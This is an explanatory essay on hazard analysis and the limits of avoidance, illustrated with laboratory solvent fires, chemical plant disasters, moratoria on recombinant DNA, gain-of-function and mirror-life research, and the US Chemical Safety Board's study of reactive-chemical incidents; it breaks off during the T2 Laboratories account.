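# Hazard analysis and the limits of avoidance in risky experiments

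## What is a hazard, and what counts as avoiding one?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways an activity could cause harm and for what would prevent each one. Engineers use it in chemical plants, the nuclear industry and civil engineering. Avoidance is simpler. People don't do the activity, or they leave out the part they think is dangerous. Anyone planning a risky experiment can use either or both, and it isn't obvious in advance how far avoidance can work without some analysis.

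The chemical industry's systematic approach to hazards dates from the early 1970s. Jones (1992), in *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries*, a glossary from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, traces it to new plants that operated under more demanding conditions and held more material, so companies could no longer rely on learning safety from their mistakes. The accident at the Flixborough chemical works in June 1974 then brought the engineers' terms into public debate, where their meanings became confused. Some of that confusion remains, and the example of an open flask of diethyl ether near a hot plate on a laboratory bench can clear up most of it.

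### The flask and the hot plate

Ether is a solvent that evaporates readily. A fire needs oxygen, a flammable vapour in the right concentration and a source of ignition, all at the same time, according to the US National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011). Ether supplies the vapour at room temperature, since its flash point (the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite) is −45 °C. The vapour catches fire without a spark or flame at about 160 °C, although a table in the same handbook gives 180 °C. The surface of a laboratory hot plate can reach 500 °C, according to Harvard University's *Hot Plate Safety* (2023). A hot plate can therefore ignite ether vapour that drifts across to it.

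If a chemist leaves ether open near a hot plate, the possible harm is a burned chemist or a burned laboratory. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm to include damage to health, property and the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the open ether near the hot plate. A trigger turns the hazard into harm, as when somebody knocks the flask over and the vapour reaches the plate. Engineers also call the trigger an initiating event, but the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines that term more strictly as the first event in the sequence, which marks the change from a normal situation to an abnormal one. In this example, the initiating event is knocking over the flask.

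Exposure depends on who or what is within reach of the hazard. A safeguard is anything that prevents the trigger, stops it from leading to harm, or limits the harm. Examples include a clamp that holds the flask upright, a fume hood that draws off the vapour, and an extinguisher. AIChE's definition is narrower and covers only measures that act after the initiating event, so it would exclude the clamp.

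Jones defines a hazard as a physical situation, so naming the ether does not fully describe the hazard. Jones points out that air and water can become hazards when they are hot and under pressure, though nobody would class either as a hazardous substance. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Hazards of Flammable Gases, Liquids & Aerosols* (2013) gives the example of diesel fuel, which will put out a lit match at room temperature but lights easily on black asphalt on a hot day.

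The ISO/IEC definition covers both substances and situations, which is convenient as long as it isn't applied too broadly. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of system safety, considers a version in which a hazard is any system state that could combine with plausible surroundings to cause an accident. Routine airline flight would then be a hazard, because a plane could fly into a storm. The chapter reserves the word for things that raise risk substantially.

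Risk is harder to define, because the authorities disagree. ISO/IEC define it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The working party behind Jones wanted the word to mean likelihood alone, so that nobody could call the same plant "high risk" in one sense and "low risk" in another. *Definitions and Terminology* cites De Moivre, who in 1711 defined risk as an expected value, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a laboratory faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire costing 100,000 dollars, and a 1 in 10 chance of a spoiled batch costing 1,000 dollars. Both have an expected loss of 100 dollars a year, but most people would worry more about the fire. It therefore seems most useful to define risk as likelihood together with severity, and to state the two numbers separately.

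ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three parts: how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether people can still escape or limit the damage. "Clearing the bench" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which part it changes.

Without the ether, there is no fuel for a heater, switch or motor to ignite, though the hot plate can still burn a hand. If the chemist needs a solvent, another one has to replace the ether. Acetone ignites at 465 °C according to the National Research Council's table, which is much higher than ether's ignition temperature but still below what a hot plate can reach.

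Removing the hot plate leaves the ether in place, along with everything else that can ignite it. The less obvious ignition sources in a laboratory include refrigerators, stirring motors, heat guns and microwave ovens. Most flammable vapours are heavier than air and can travel. Vapour from large spills has run down stairwells and lift shafts and caught fire a storey below. Emory University's *Fire Safety in Laboratories* (2016), which draws on an actual laboratory fire, sensibly advises chemists who only need to stir to use a plain stirrer instead of a combined hot plate and stirrer. But the plain stirrer may also produce sparks, because magnetic stirrers generally have motors with carbon brushes. The National Research Council calls for non-sparking motors wherever flammable vapour may be present.

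Switching a hot plate off is also not the same as removing it, because the plate can keep heating. The University of Waterloo's *Hot Plate Safe Work Practices* (2023) describes a 2003 case at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. A researcher turned the dial to zero, noticed the click and saw the indicator light go out, but the coils stayed live. A beaker of oil overheated and started a fire in the fume hood.

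Removing people from a laboratory keeps them from being burned, but a fire can still happen exactly as before. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, makes the same point about physical barriers, which lower the risk but leave the hazard in place. The laboratory may still burn down, which is also harm under the ISO/IEC definition.

The idea of a necessary causal factor, from *Definitions and Terminology*, helps explain the difference between these acts. A necessary causal factor of an event is something without which the event would not have occurred. Fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition are each necessary causal factors of a fire, so removing any one of them prevents it. The hot plate is only one of many possible sources of ignition, so a fire could still start without it. The ether is the only fuel on the bench, assuming nothing else flammable is nearby, so removing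 it prevents a fire.

### What people mean by avoiding

People say "avoid" for all of these, and for waiting as well. At least three meanings are worth keeping apart.

One way to avoid a danger is not to do the activity that creates it. The magazine Safety+Health describes a worker who has a minor accident at a sampling station. The investigation covers training, protective equipment and the details of the station, and the magazine raises the question of whether anyone asked if the worker needed to take the sample. If the sample was unnecessary, dropping it prevents every accident that taking it could cause, including kinds that no investigator has thought of. Dropping it also means giving up whatever the sample was for.

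A different approach is to leave out only the part of an experiment believed to be dangerous. A chemist might still use ether, for example, but not a hot plate. This reduces the danger only to the extent that the belief about that part is correct. A false belief may go unnoticed for a long time, because the experiment still runs and usually no fire starts.

Another option is to postpone the experiment until more is known. The closest regulatory term is probably the precautionary principle, which OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines in its 2021 risk lexicon as protective action against an identified hazard when there is little or no reliable evidence on the extent of the risk. Delay is one form such action can take. Postponing helps only if somebody uses the time to find the missing information. A chemist who puts off working with ether for a month and learns nothing more faces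 the same risk a month later. Even the precautionary principle, which is meant for cases where the extent of the risk is poorly known, applies only after somebody has identified a hazard.

Safety professionals have a standard way of ranking protective measures, the hierarchy of controls. The version in NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American institute for research on safety at work, has five levels, in order of general effectiveness:

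1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The chemist finds a route that needs no flammable solvent.
2. Substitution puts something safer in its place, such as dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent with a flash point of 95 °C.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching people by physical means, for instance a fume hood.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, procedures and limits on who may enter.
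5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and safety glasses, comes last.

Elimination ranks first because, in NIOSH's words, "no exposure can occur", so nobody has to remember a rule or wear protective equipment. ISO/IEC use a shorter ranking (design, then guards, then information for users). They reason that protective features built into the design are likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. This reasoning underlies what engineers call inherently safer design. At Livermore, the hot plate's switch failed, which could not have happened if there had been no hot plate.

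Elimination and substitution are often cheap at the design stage but hard to apply to an existing process. NIOSH wants users to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones, including how the substitute will combine with other things in the workplace. ISO/IEC warn drafters about measures that reduce one risk but create another that is intolerable.

The ways of clearing the bench also belong to different levels. Removing the ether is elimination. Keeping people out by a rule is an administrative control, one step from the bottom. Removing the hot plate eliminates the plate as a source of burns, but it removes only one of the things that could ignite the ether. The National Research Council treats strict control of ignition sources as the main approach when chemists cannot always control the vapour. Someone who says they "avoided the danger" could mean any of these.

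The hierarchy also applies only to hazards that somebody has already found. In the ISO/IEC procedure, users identify each hazard before they estimate or reduce any risk. In the guide, "safe" therefore means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. ISO/IEC say the public misunderstands the word as meaning protected from all hazards.

### Why experiments are harder

In routine work, experience fills many of the gaps. If a procedure has run n times without an accident, and the runs are alike and independent, one can put a rough upper limit on the chance p of an accident per run. The probability of n accident-free runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand accident-free runs therefore suggest, with 95% confidence, a chance of no more than about 0.3% per run. This calculation doesn't require knowing how an accident would happen, but it applies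 to the next run only if that run is like the earlier ones.

Experimenters do the work because the outcome is uncertain, which means that condition almost inherently fails. On the first run, there are no earlier runs to draw on. Stanford University's *Risk Assessment* similarly separates repeated operations, for which laboratories write standard operating procedures, from first-time experiments, before which every researcher should assess the risks. The assessment can also help when someone changes the scale, reagents or conditions of an established procedure.

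The National Research Council's checklist for chemists includes questions that make little sense for a settled routine, such as whether the experiment might generate new or unknown substances, and how gas production and temperature will change in a scaled-up reaction. Published data are of limited help, because test laboratories measure flammability limits in uniform mixtures of vapour and air, while vapour in a real room collects in pockets. Common practice is to allow only 10% of the lowest concentration that burns, which for ether means about 0.19% of the air instead of 1.9%. Stanford suggests a trial at smaller scale or with a less hazardous material. How well the trial predicts the full experiment depends on whether the danger grows with scale, and judging that requires some idea of where the danger comes from.

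Much of the work on artificial intelligence is experimental in the same sense. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers step by step until the model does better at some task. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more selective set of material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule marks the attempts, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. Developers need such tests because they do not write a model's abilities by hand and cannot reliably infer them from the numbers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

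The National Research Council advises chemists to replace open flames with electrical heating whenever possible. A chemist who concluded that they only needed to avoid flames might put a hot plate beside the ether, whose vapour can ignite on a hot surface without a flame. A colleague who keeps no ether in the building is safe from this fire even without knowing anything about ignition temperatures. Most people who run dangerous experiments are between these two cases, since they want to keep the activity but remove the danger. Must they know what triggers the harm in order to know what to avoid?

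## When is giving up a dangerous activity enough?

An experimenter can sometimes prevent a harm without knowing what would trigger it, as the laboratory without ether shows. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, applied this idea to whole chemical plants in his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He suggested that companies eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012). The lecture was an early statement of inherently safer design.

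### What you don't have can't leak

The accident at Flixborough prompted Kletz to publish the argument as an article in 1978, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. The works held a large stock of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used to make nylon, which escaped when a temporary bypass pipe failed. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, have no doubt that the poor engineering of the bypass was the principal cause, but they add that a smaller stock would have made the consequences much less severe. A cooler stock would have too, since the cyclohexane was above its normal boiling point and only pressure kept it liquid. Although a better bypass would have prevented this leak, a smaller stock would have limited the damage from a leak anywhere in the plant.

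In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a very toxic chemical, leaked from a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, meaning the plant made it in one step and used it up in a later one. Storing it was "convenient but nonessential", according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Within a year of the disaster many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

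Water got into a tank at Bhopal and started a runaway reaction, but people still disagree about how it got in. Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, blamed sabotage, while others blame the washing of nearby pipes. Bhopal is an especially good example for Kletz because an empty tank would have been safe in either case.

Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes four ways to make a design inherently safer. Designers can minimise, which means keeping less of the dangerous material. One European company stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, until it developed a process that made phosgene on demand and fed it directly into the next step. Designers can also substitute something less hazardous, as when a swimming pool uses a solid chlorinating agent instead of cylinders of chlorine gas. They can moderate, which means using the same material in a milder form.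 In one plant, replacing pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to 10. They can also simplify. A company that made methyl acetate went from ten major pieces of equipment to three and got rid of many pipes, flanges and instruments.

Only some of this is avoidance in the strict sense. The ammonia plant still has ammonia, which somebody has to manage. Minimising also takes some analysis unless the remaining amount is zero. Hendershot's ideal is a stock so small that losing all of it would do no significant damage, so a designer has to work out how much damage a given amount could do.

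Removing one hazard can also move the risk somewhere else. Early refrigerators used refrigerants that were toxic, flammable or both, such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and hydrocarbons. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which removed the dangers of fire and poisoning. Decades later scientists discovered that CFCs could damage the environment, and countries began to phase them out. Some designers have since gone back to isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon, but their home refrigerators need as little as 120 grams of it.

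The engineers who chose CFCs were right that they reduced the risk of fire and poisoning. But CFCs caused a new harm through the atmosphere, which the engineers hadn't included in their comparison. Hendershot therefore recommends calling a design inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and checking every other hazard separately.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest that giving up an activity is enough by itself when four things are true:

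1. The harm comes only from that activity. Otherwise people can give it up and still suffer the harm from another source.
2. People know where the activity begins and ends. Somebody who thinks they have stopped may still be doing the dangerous part.
3. Everyone who could do the activity abstains, or at least everyone whose accident could reach the people at risk.
4. Abstaining creates no comparable danger, either from a substitute or from the loss of whatever the activity was for.

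A chemist who neither has nor needs ether meets all four conditions with respect to ether fires. The third is easy to meet here because an ether fire stays local. However much ether a laboratory in another city keeps, a fire there won't spread to the chemist's own laboratory.

If an organism can spread by itself, a single laboratory could expose everyone, so a halt protects people reliably only if every laboratory keeps to it. Suppose 50 laboratories could do an experiment, and each independently has a 2% chance of going ahead despite an agreement not to. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five laboratories, it is about 10%. Real laboratories influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a halt is easier to keep in a small field. Pauses in training AI models face the same difficulty if other developers carry on.

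Avoidance is attractive because none of the conditions requires knowing the trigger. They do require knowing something about the harm, such as where else it could come from, which acts lead to it and how far it can spread. Biologists have tried to give up dangerous experiments at least three times since the 1970s, and each time they had to decide exactly what to give up.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* points out that Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer were pioneers of the field. In July 1974, they and other scientists signed a letter in *Science* asking their colleagues to hold off on some of the work.

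The signatories asked for a halt only to recombinant DNA experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. They worried because *E. coli*, the bacterium most laboratories used, also lives in the human gut. A modified strain might therefore colonise a laboratory worker, spread to other people and pass its new genes to other bacteria. Nobody had seen this happen, but without some account of how harm could occur, the signatories would have had no reason to pick these experiments over any others.

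In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to end the moratorium for most of the work. They kept a few experiments off limits and decided to match the containment for the rest to each experiment's estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed rules in 1976. The rules had four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For riskier combinations of DNA, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

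Avoidance lasted about seven months before a kind of hazard analysis replaced it. Researchers used the delay well, working out which experiments needed which precautions. Conditions also favoured the moratorium, because the field was small and the two classes of experiment were clear enough for people to follow. It is hard to tell from such a short halt whether a permanent one would have held.

Some scientists thought the rules covered too much, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but later considered the restrictions a mistake. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, thought the 1976 rules allowed too much, partly because nobody can recall a new form of life once it is out. The disagreement was mostly about how likely the bacteria were to survive and spread, and there was little evidence on that at the time. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as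 evidence and experience accumulated.

In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed moving the boundary again by replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards. The current rules apply to institutions because they work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), the new rules would apply to work with a known or potential risk to human health, including work with unmodified disease-causing microbes. The current boundary is based on a technique, so it leaves out many agents that could infect a laboratory worker just as easily. The proposal is a draft, open for comment until 19 October 2026.

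### Making pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of the controversy is about experiments that make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had engineered a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin soon presented similar results. Rozell (2020) recounts the dispute that followed in *Dangerous Science*. Both teams wanted to find out how easily the virus could naturally become a more serious threat. Critics worried that the research could cause an accidental pandemic and that the published methods could help bioterrorists.

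Leading influenza laboratories agreed to a voluntary moratorium in January 2012, and about a year later the US government issued new guidelines for funding the kind of work they had paused. It's hard to say how bad an accident would have been. Rozell reports estimates that H5N1 kills from 1% to 60% of the people it infects, compared with perhaps 2% to 5% for the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions.

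The American government went further in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous and asked researchers already doing such work to pause. The restrictions soon proved too broad in places, and NIH exempted some projects, including work to develop animal models of MERS. The government also commissioned a formal risk-benefit analysis, but Rozell notes that it failed to resolve the controversy. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began to review proposals case by case.

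Another round began in May 2025, just before a stricter policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued an executive order on 5 May. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. In September 2025, critics of the research told the American magazine Reason (2025) that they feared the administration would never bring in meaningful restrictions.

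The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread and recreating one that has died out. Earlier American rules relied on lists of agents, and the government describes the new policy as a shift to a risk-based approach.

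Researchers can't follow this ban without analysing the hazard. Before applying for funding, a scientist has to decide whether the proposed work might lead to one of the seven outcomes, and confirm the decision in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the work, a single national review body examines a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the experiment out of the prohibited area. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it technically possible but highly unlikely. People can only apply this test if they have some idea of how the experiment would produce the outcome.

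An experiment on tuberculosis may produce an outcome that sounds dangerous without the consequences that a restriction is meant to prevent. Government funders suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so scientists question whether this work belongs with research that might start a pandemic. Some of the suspended projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

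Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, objects that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology also thinks the categories are too broad. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training to do the research safely. Criticism from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch is perhaps more telling, because he has long argued for stricter oversight. He thinks the policy leaves so much uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports.

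As of early October 2026, much of this is unsettled. The new policy is out, but the paused projects stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements, according to an NIH notice, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the agency's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The review body is due by about 18 October. CIDRAP expects implementation in mid-November, which fits the 120 days that one part of the policy gives agencies to issue guidance. Another part gives them 180 days, which would mean mid-January 2027.

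Abstaining does poorly on the four conditions here. Pandemics also arise naturally, including those of 1957 and 1968, which each killed more than a million people. The prohibition covers only federally funded research. The officials who wrote it acknowledge that stopping privately funded work in the United States would take a new law, and other countries can continue regardless. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that many infectious-disease experts also fear that giving up the research would leave people less prepared for natural outbreaks. A halt can still remove one route to a pandemic, an accident with a virus that wouldn't otherwise exist. That may well be worth doing, but it isn't enough to make people safe from pandemics.

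Rozell suggests an approach closer to Kletz's. Scientists could use a risk-benefit assessment to look for inherently safer techniques that answer the same question, rather than to decide whether the work goes ahead. This substitution would preserve the purpose of the research, but only if scientists can find such a technique.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms, mirror images of each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, called mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from these opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and nothing like it exists in nature.

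In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* summarises their reasoning. Immune systems recognise many threats by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade much of the immune response in people, animals and plants. Many of the viruses and predators that normally control bacteria probably couldn't attack it either. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Containment would help, but a mirror bacterium could still escape through human error or evolution. The scientists estimated that the ability to create one was at least a decade away.

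Mirror bacteria are probably the strongest of the three cases for avoidance. They don't exist, so the harm could only come from somebody making them. The benefits of a whole mirror organism also seem small. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a lead author of the warning, told Smithsonian magazine's sources that ordinary biology could provide the same benefits. She had worked towards a mirror cell herself. She and John Glass wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the call for a ban was a rare exception to their support for scientific freedom.

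Yet the decision to abstain came from a hazard analysis, as there had been no accident to learn from. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times, a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and several signatories had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They changed their minds after working through how a mirror bacterium might feed, survive and infect. Some of this analysis pointed towards safety. For instance, a mirror cell would find fewer nutrients it could use, so the group had to judge whether it could still grow.

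So far nobody seems to be defying the recommendation. Supporters of the halt wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against it after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Mint offers five reasons why the halt has held:

- The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable.
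- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No country had staked its competitive position on being first.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

All of this is plausible, although one case can't show that all five were necessary. It's also easier to abstain from something that nobody can do yet. The Think Global Health piece includes a warning that scientific self-restraint won't be enough once the technology is feasible, because it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor. Adamala would like a treaty but doubts that countries will agree on one. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms but doesn't cover private or foreign work.

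Deciding which earlier research should stop is harder. A mirror bacterium would need many components that scientists also want for other reasons. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, recommends that work on mirror molecules continue because it doesn't directly enable anyone to create the bacteria. A text from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, similarly lists large benefits and few risks for the molecules, and suggests that mapping the steps between a molecule and an organism might help people set clear limits on research.

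Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror molecules, is wary of where those lines might be drawn. Zhu supported caution in 2024 but didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) objected that after researchers had discussed the risks and benefits for more than 30 years, the conversation had jumped within a few months to hard limits on basic research and funding. On this view, a boundary drawn around precursors would stop useful chemistry to prevent something that may never be possible.

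In *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, five other scholars call for "a clear, practicable line" for the precursor work, so that scientists and funders can tell what is acceptable. JCVI lists two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, among the *Science* warning's authors. People can evidently agree that the final organism is too dangerous to make and still find it unclear which precursor work is acceptable.

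Ribosomes build proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine, but a mirror bacterium would need one too. If a ribosome is only one of many difficult steps, a ban on making one would block a lot of useful work and prevent little harm. If making one removes the main obstacle, it would be too late to act once somebody is assembling a whole cell. The American policy doesn't settle the matter, because it names only the creation of mirror organisms. The decision on a mirror ribosome proposal would presumably depend on whether experts saw a non-trivial chance that the work would lead to a living cell, and they would have to estimate how many steps remained and how hard each one was.

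## Why does avoiding listed dangers leave other triggers in place?

People can avoid a dangerous activity only if they know where it begins, and scientists haven't settled that for mirror ribosomes. Regulators have had to draw a similar line for chemicals that companies use every day, and they usually do it by listing dangerous substances. We can judge how well these lists work from a long record of accidents. A company that keeps none of the listed substances looks as safe as the chemist who keeps no ether.

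The company is that safe only if the danger comes from single substances. This is mostly true of ether, which needs only air and some heat to burn. But many other chemicals are harmless or dangerous depending on what they touch, how hot they are and how much there is.

### Combinations, heat and scale

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates why chemical accidents happen. Its *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) describes three kinds of dangerous reactivity. Some materials decompose violently when heated or struck. Some mixtures produce heat faster than the vessel can lose it, which engineers call a runaway reaction. Other chemicals are stable alone but react violently with each other.

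The Board began its study after a 1998 explosion at a New Jersey dye plant, where "two relatively stable materials reacted together violently", according to CSB's *Justification 2003*. Workers can also mix incompatible chemicals by mistake. In 1999, a night-shift supervisor at a Michigan leather company assumed that a truck was carrying the "pickle acid" usually delivered on his shift, and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The load reacted with the tank's contents to produce hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, which killed the driver.

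Listing every dangerous combination of chemicals would be hard. A site with 50 chemicals has 1,225 possible pairs, and the more than 200,000 chemicals listed under national and international regulations make about 20 billion pairs. A list of pairs would also leave out dangers that depend on temperature. At an Arkansas warehouse in 1997, workers put sacks of a pesticide too close to a hot pipe. The pesticide probably decomposed and gave off flammable vapour, and an explosion killed three firefighters.

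Scale matters because a reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If a vessel keeps its shape while its width grows by a factor of k, the heat produced grows by k³ but the wall area grows only by k², so each litre has 1/k as much wall to cool it. A reactor of about 9,300 litres is about 21 times as wide as a one-litre reactor of the same shape, so each litre has about 1/21 as much wall. As the mixture heats up, reaction rates typically rise exponentially, whereas the flow of heat through the wall rises roughly in proportion to the temperature difference, so past a certain point the wall can't remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it.

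### The 167 incidents

To find out how common these accidents were, the Board searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports. It looked for uncontrolled reactions between January 1980 and June 2001 that had serious consequences, such as an injury, significant property damage or an evacuation. It excluded simple combustion, as well as accidents in laboratories, transport, mining and explosives manufacturing. It found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. Only a quarter of the incidents happened in chemical reactors, and many of the others involved storage tanks, drums, mixers or dryers.

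Over half of the incidents involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules didn't cover. One set of rules, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), protects workers. It requires companies to analyse hazards and run a safety programme if they have enough of any of 137 listed chemicals, or a large quantity of flammable liquid or gas. The other set, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), protects the public and the environment, and has similar requirements and its own list.

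| Were the chemicals covered? | OSHA's rules | EPA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% |
| No | 50% | 60% |
| Unclear | 20% | 20% |

OSHA's rules missed between 50% and 70% of the incidents, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved chemicals they covered.

OSHA chose the reactive chemicals for its list from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) table, which rates the instability of substances from 0 (normally stable, even in a fire) to 4. It listed the 38 chemicals rated 3 or 4. Only about 10% of the incidents involved chemicals with those ratings, while nearly 60% involved chemicals that were unrated or rated 0. NFPA had designed the ratings for emergency crews and told the Board that they were not a sufficient basis on their own for a regulatory list.

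In 1995, Napp Technologies in New Jersey was blending two powders with ratings of 1 and 2, so neither was on OSHA's list. Water probably got into the blender by accident, and the explosion and fire killed five employees. Another company's safety data sheet gave the blended product a rating of 3. Six labour unions then asked OSHA to add chemicals rated 1 and 2 to its list. The Board found that even this longer list would have included fewer than half of the chemicals in its 167 incidents.

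The Board counted incidents from before OSHA's rules existed, so the percentages in the table show how many incidents the lists would cover, not how well the rules worked. The Board also couldn't tell whether each process was large enough for the rules to apply. It is unclear how many incidents the search missed. Companies had reported to EPA only a quarter of the incidents that the Board found for the five years from June 1994. OSHA's database held 70% of all the incidents, but none was marked as reactive. The Board therefore declined to infer rates or trends.

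The most important missing number may be how much of each chemical companies use. If unlisted chemicals make up nearly all of what industry handles, they could cause most of the accidents while being much safer per ton than the listed ones. The study is good evidence that a company can have a fatal reaction without any listed chemical, but much weaker evidence that OSHA listed the wrong chemicals.

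The Board had information on causes for only 37 of the incidents. More than 60% of those involved poor practices for identifying or evaluating hazards, but only one involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. Over 90% of all 167 incidents involved hazards already described in public literature.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, couldn't have looked up its hazard, because the chemicals it used to make a petrol additive were on neither federal list. OSHA later tested the mixture from the first step of the process and decided it didn't count as a flammable liquid either. CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traces how the process led to one of the most powerful explosions the Board had investigated.

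The owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had no experience with reactive processes. The chemist worked from old patents, which explained how to make the additive but generally not what could go wrong, and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The first step gave off heat, as intended. By the chemist's account, no test went above 193 °C. The Board later found that above about 199 °C the sodium in the mixture starts a second reaction, with the solvent, that is much more violent than the first.

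The small reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling, and the owners learned only during production that the full-scale process needed cooling. Three of their first ten full-size batches, in 2004, became unexpectedly hot. The owners changed the recipe from batch to batch, so they never isolated the cause. A design consultant had pointed out the need for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which examines what could happen if a process departs from its plan, but the Board found no evidence that anyone did one. After batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, T2 increased its batch size by a third, again with no recorded analysis.

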